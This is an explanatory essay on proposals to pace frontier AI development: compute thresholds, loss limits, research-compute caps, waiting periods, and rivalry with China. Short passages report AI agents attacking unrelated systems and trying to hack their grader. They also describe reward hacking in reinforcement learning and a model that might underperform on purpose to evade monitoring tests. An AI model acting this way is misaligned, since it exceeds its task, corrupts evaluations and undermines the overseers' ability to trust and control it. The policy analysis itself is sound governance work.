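The limit of 16 chips is meant to make serious violations slow. In 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation, 16 H100s would need five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP and 500 years to reach 10²⁶. But they would pass the lower limit of 10²² FLOP in 18 days, so that limit would depend heavily on people obeying it.

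Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, which many universities and small companies can afford. Sastry and colleagues recommended leaving small-scale computing alone to protect privacy and limit the costs, so a regime that monitors every cluster that size would go far beyond their proposal. MIRI's team accepts that its plan would give up useful AI, end the American lead, expose some secrets and create opportunities for authoritarian governments, but thinks a race to superintelligence is worse.

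MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* defends the low limits because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would need. Setting the cap too high could have irreversible results, so the team prefers to err on the low side. A commenter on MIRI's post thought that 10²⁰ FLOP, about 27 hours on one H100 at full speed, might be enough for superintelligence. No government could enforce a limit that low, so the commenter thought a good plan shouldn't depend on enforcing one.

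A fixed cap also loses its effect if research continues. With methods improving threefold a year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in five years would match one of 2.4 × 10²⁶ today, which is close to the frontier. The draft therefore also restricts research on better training methods. This may be the hardest part to enforce, because research leaves far less physical evidence than a data centre. Some of the necessary knowledge already exists. Magic's run of 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, which matched the base model of a leading Chinese system, would need only approval under the draft.

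Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP has made some supporters of international agreements less optimistic. One commenter, backslashN, called it "really bad news" for agreements that rely on checking compute. One proposal, Plan A, would make new training methods public, on the theory that every cluster large enough to exploit them would be monitored. If 32,500 H100s are enough to exploit them, that theory looks doubtful. Another commenter concluded that a pause under Plan A couldn't last as long as its designers hoped.

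Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. He guesses that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and that, with better methods, an equally good model would now take about 10²⁶. If only models well beyond that level are dangerous, governments have some time before small clusters matter. If Fable's level is already too dangerous, a cap has to be low enough to require the near-complete tracking that MIRI proposes, which gets harder to set up each year as methods improve and the number of chips grows.

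MIRI's team says its agreement would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it now, but that the political will doesn't exist. Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) repeated this when they republished the proposal in July. The agreement depends on the United States and China, whose relations have since become more strained. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures the day after Washington announced its rule on rented chips, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

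## Could companies agree to slow down?

AI companies could also agree to limit themselves without waiting for a treaty. In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to "pace" automated AI development. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as controlling when developers reach a given level of capability. By December, leaders at Anthropic and OpenAI had proposed limits for the whole industry, though they disagree about what to limit. Each company also said it had delayed some of its own training.

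### Amodei's argument

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave two reasons for slowing down. One is that AI has advanced drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems have become better at helping to build their successors. Amodei fears this process, called recursive self-improvement, could outrun developers' ability to understand and control their models.

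The other is an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A large group of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading their work. They did little damage, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, similar but more capable agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

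Amodei thinks calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. Researchers can learn a lot from today's models, so he believes an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei proposed that each company give outside evaluators employee-level access, and Anthropic committed to this on its own. He also wants companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments to seek an understanding with authoritarian states. He says some useful coordination between companies is legally difficult and needs government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*, reports that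 Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly backed Amodei's essay, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more cautious and the White House pushed back.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei turns to legislation. He wants compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and he wants the government to be able to block a model that poses an unacceptable risk, even if the company uses it only internally. He also proposes that a company wait 60 to 90 days after finishing a much more capable model before using it to improve future models. He still rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

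### How much time does Anthropic's delay buy?

In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to better protect the model's parameters and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that more than 100 technical employees have moved to safety work from teams such as pretraining and reinforcement learning. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research meant to make models more capable.

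Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, thinks the delay matters much less for safety. It estimates that the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though it thinks the true figure is slightly higher (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

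The main reason is that Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the run will start with better methods. If methods become tenfold more efficient each year, six weeks of progress makes a run about 1.3 times as efficient. A run planned for 90 days could then reach the same performance in 69, recovering half of the six weeks. With threefold yearly progress, it would recover about 11 days. Meanwhile, researchers can use the idle chips for experiments and keep improving existing models with reinforcement learning. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic already had an unreleased model in November that was clearly more capable than Fable 5.2.

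A waiting period should slow progress more, because it makes researchers work with older AI assistants. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, kept throughout the period of rapid automation, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. For a wait of 60 to 90 days, the estimated delays are about two months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively. The second delay is probably longer because each delayed model also slows work on the next one.

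These figures are medians of wide ranges from a model of how AI progress might speed up, so the comparison between measures is more useful than the exact numbers. The estimate of 2 to 3 days also covers only the pretraining delay. Moving 100 people out of capabilities work could slow Anthropic as well, and six weeks spent on security could be worthwhile even if it didn't delay dangerous capabilities.

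### A limit on pretraining loss

When OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss record in November, he also proposed that developers agree on "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. They would cross each limit only after their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. "We must establish a stopping point," he told *MIT Technology Review*, as quoted in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

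According to The Rupture Brief, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the company had already paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, and that this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Neither their essay nor Pachocki's includes a way for anyone outside the company to check.

Loss has an advantage over training compute as a measure, because it also falls when methods improve. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus made this point in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes. Under a compute limit, a company that gets three times as much from every chip could still train a better model, while a loss limit would stop its pretraining at the same level of performance.

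凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Jared Kaplan of Anthropic welcomed the idea of shared measures but raised three objections to relying on loss. The first was that loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

Kaplan's second objection is that a company could change its training so that the model's measured loss gets worse but the model doesn't. It could do this by switching to longer tokens. If the new tokens are 10% longer and the model predicts the text just as well overall, each token carries 10% more information, so a loss of 0.732 becomes 0.805. Measuring loss per byte of text would fix this, but other tricks are harder to rule out. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the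 letter Z. It could be extremely capable, yet its loss would be infinite on any text containing a Z.

Auditors would notice that and could catch subtler tricks by reading the training code and data. They could also briefly train the model further to bring out abilities the company had hidden. But Larsen and colleagues point out that honest changes can look like cheating. For example, a company might have good reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at once, which could also make its loss worse.

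Third, Kaplan expects a limit on pretraining to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a model can learn to exploit mistakes in how its work is graded. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage, and says there is evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

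Larsen and colleagues raise what seems to be the most serious objection. They think reinforcement learning alone may already be enough to turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then help build smarter models despite the limit. They still support Pachocki's proposal as a first standard that companies could extend to other stages of training. Each company now measures loss on its own code, but Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily build a shared test set to fix this.

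Kaplan would keep measuring loss, since it helps forecast how strong a model will be. But he would also measure the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These cover more of what people worry about but are harder to measure. For example, a model that is good at evading monitoring might do badly on purpose in a test of that ability.

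### Moving compute away from capabilities research

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Larsen and Dean, who are also at the AI Futures Project, propose limiting the share of a company's computing that goes to making AI more capable. Their plan allows any kind of model and any size of training run, but gives researchers fewer chips.

The company would start by logging everything its chips do. Each entry would record the chip-hours used and who used them. For research, the company would also keep the code and data. For customer use, it would also record the model, the number of tokens and whether the output is later used in training.

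The company would then convert its chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and have AI and human reviewers sort the work. Capabilities research includes training better models, experiments on methods and data, and the AI agents that help with any of this. Work that improves both safety and capabilities also counts. The company would also estimate how much of its computing sat idle.

The table shows an imaginary company before and after the change. Capabilities research here includes the small amount of customer use that feeds into training.

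| Use of computing | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

In the full plan on their website, Larsen and Dean suggest that companies publish such a breakdown every two weeks. The companies would also explain their methods, estimate their error rate and describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that they had classed as something other than capabilities research. Larger projects would be more likely to be chosen. These disclosures would first go in the safety frameworks that California requires, and later in financial reports or another form where a false statement brings real penalties.

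Finally, an outside auditor would check the disclosure. Larsen and Dean concede that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, since a company could leave some computing out of its records or describe capabilities work as something else. They argue that extra auditing measures could hold the error to about 6% even if the company tried to mislead the auditor, but nobody has yet shown that this estimate holds in practice. If the 6% refers to all the company's computing, a company reporting 15% for capabilities research might really be using 21%.

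A cap on capabilities research would depend heavily on how auditors define that research, because many projects are hard to classify. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) recommend counting doubtful cases as capabilities research and ignoring work that uses very little computing power. The simplest definition would count everything an AI company does, but then the cap would also limit safety research and services for customers.

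### How much would a compute cap slow things down?

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of a company's computing from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. A simple calculation gives a similar figure. Cutting that share from 66% to 15% reduces research compute by a factor of 4.4. If the company's total computing grows fourfold a year, as OpenAI's roughly does, research compute will return to its original level after about 13 months.

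A percentage cap therefore delays growth in research compute but doesn't stop it. The cap might help the company buy more chips, since the company would have more computing to sell. In the example, the share serving customers rises 2.7-fold, which would suit a company like Anthropic that has had more demand than it could serve. To hold research compute steady, the cap would have to fall every year or limit the number of chip-hours instead of the percentage. Larsen and Dean think a one-year delay probably isn't enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to set up something more lasting.

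A company could also give safety research more computing power without slowing capabilities research, by taking it from customers. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, built an economic model of this choice. In one version, the chance of catastrophe is 75% if development goes ahead at full speed. Moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, cuts it to 51%. In another version, the chance falls from 25% to 14%. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capabilities research lowered the chance by only about one more percentage point.

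This is a reason to doubt whether most of the freed computing should go to customers, as it does in Larsen and Dean's example. But Gan's model limits how long any capability can be delayed, which rules out the long slowdowns that the AI Futures Project wants. The result also depends on how much safety researchers learn from extra computing, which nobody knows.

### What should a limit measure?

The table compares four kinds of limit. A company could use several of them together.

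| Limit on | What outsiders could verify | What can still grow | What existing chips can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of a training run | Total FLOP, from chip records | Experiments, methods, number of runs | More runs under the limit, experiments, serving customers |
| Pretraining loss | Score on a shared test set | Reinforcement learning, unused pretraining methods | Reinforcement learning, experiments, serving customers |
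| Share of compute for capabilities research | Chip-hours in each category | Total compute, methods | Serving customers, safety research |
| Measured capability | Results of outside tests | Everything, until a model reaches the limit | Anything, until a model reaches the limit |

A limit on run size is familiar from existing laws, but companies could easily work around it. With the 1.74 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI had at the end of 2025, a company could carry out about 50 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP each at once. It could use those runs to find better methods, or to train many specialised models instead of one large one. A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would barely have affected most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

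A cap on research compute covers experiments as well as final runs, so it is harder to get around by changing how a model is trained. But it requires much more intrusive checking, because auditors have to know what nearly every chip is doing. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that almost any limit on research would need records of this. For example, if a company promises not to use a new model for research, someone has to check that it isn't using the model that way on unmonitored chips.

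A capability limit doesn't restrict harmless work, but it depends on tests that come late and can miss abilities. Amodei wants the government to block models that cross a capability threshold unless safety has improved to match. Lifland supports giving the government that power, but expects many of its judgements to be disputed because the science of assessing these risks is still weak. A compute cap, by contrast, takes effect without anyone having to prove that a particular model is dangerous.

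Waiting periods limit which models a company can use for research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Lifland and Dean (2026, posting as elifland and romeo) judge compute caps to be about as good as waiting periods or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately and a waiting period has advantages over the long term. A California bill introduced on 8 December contains both, according to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

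Each of these limits allows a buildup that could speed progress later. Under a loss limit, researchers keep finding better methods that they can't yet use in a large run. If methods become three times as efficient in a year and the company's chips quadruple, its first run after the limit ends could have 12 times the effective compute of its last run before the limit. A company under a research cap could move its chips back to capabilities research almost immediately, and one under a waiting period would have stronger models ready to use.

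Larsen and colleagues reply that a delay is still worthwhile if the time gained matters more than the faster progress afterwards, and that companies could lift a limit gradually. Their argument is convincing only if companies use the time well. A year's delay followed by a sudden 12-fold jump could leave safety researchers less time to study each new level of capability than they would have had without the limit.

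A cap on research compute seems the best of the four options for slowing progress soon, because it also limits the experiments that produce better methods. It works only if auditors can get complete records, and no frontier company is known to have provided them. Capability tests would be more useful for deciding when to tighten or relax the cap.

### What if rivals don't join?

The usual objection is that a company that slows down alone loses ground to one that doesn't. Anthropic has made this argument itself. In a commentary on *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Downes (2026) reports Anthropic's earlier statement that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the missing wider discussion.

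Amodei says safety practices spread from one company to another. When new recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular practice, he tells them to say so to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies soon become more interested in it. That may work for a practice that demands little of a company, but it seems less likely to work for a long delay that would make a company lose its lead. The delays so far have been short, and Anthropic and OpenAI decided on theirs separately.

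In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that the industry can restrain itself at all. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that bank supervisors matter because the government can punish a bank. He also notes that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock-market listing. Amodei's second essay partly answers this by calling for legislation, which would also bind companies that refused to join a voluntary agreement.

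American law can't bind Chinese developers, however. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so a one-year slowdown could erase their lead if Chinese companies kept their present pace. Lifland and colleagues argue that Chinese companies would slow down too, because they learn partly by training on the output of American models and could steal American methods, and they would have less to copy if American models improved more slowly. This would slow a company that mostly follows much more than one with strong researchers of its own.

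The United States also has about nine times as much AI compute as China, according to *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026). Parrack thinks this advantage matters more than a lead of a few months, because AI systems increasingly do the research themselves and a country with more chips can run more of them. If American developers put 15% of their country's compute into capabilities research and Chinese developers put in 66% of theirs, the Americans would still have about twice as much compute for that research.

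But that compute is divided between competing companies. In the same example, an American company with a fifth of the national total would have less than half the research compute that China could assemble by pooling its own. Parrack considers this possibility, as well as the risks that export controls fail or that the United States loses its lead by accident. The compute advantage makes a slowdown of some months look manageable, but it is less reassuring about one lasting several years.

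Lifland thinks it would take many years to learn how to make superintelligent AI safe with high confidence, far longer than America's lead over China. He therefore wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China. If China refused and seemed determined to race, he would have American companies resume, but as slowly as they could without falling behind. Amodei rejects the pause but also wants coordination with China. He welcomes a hotline that the two governments have agreed to set up for reporting AI incidents.
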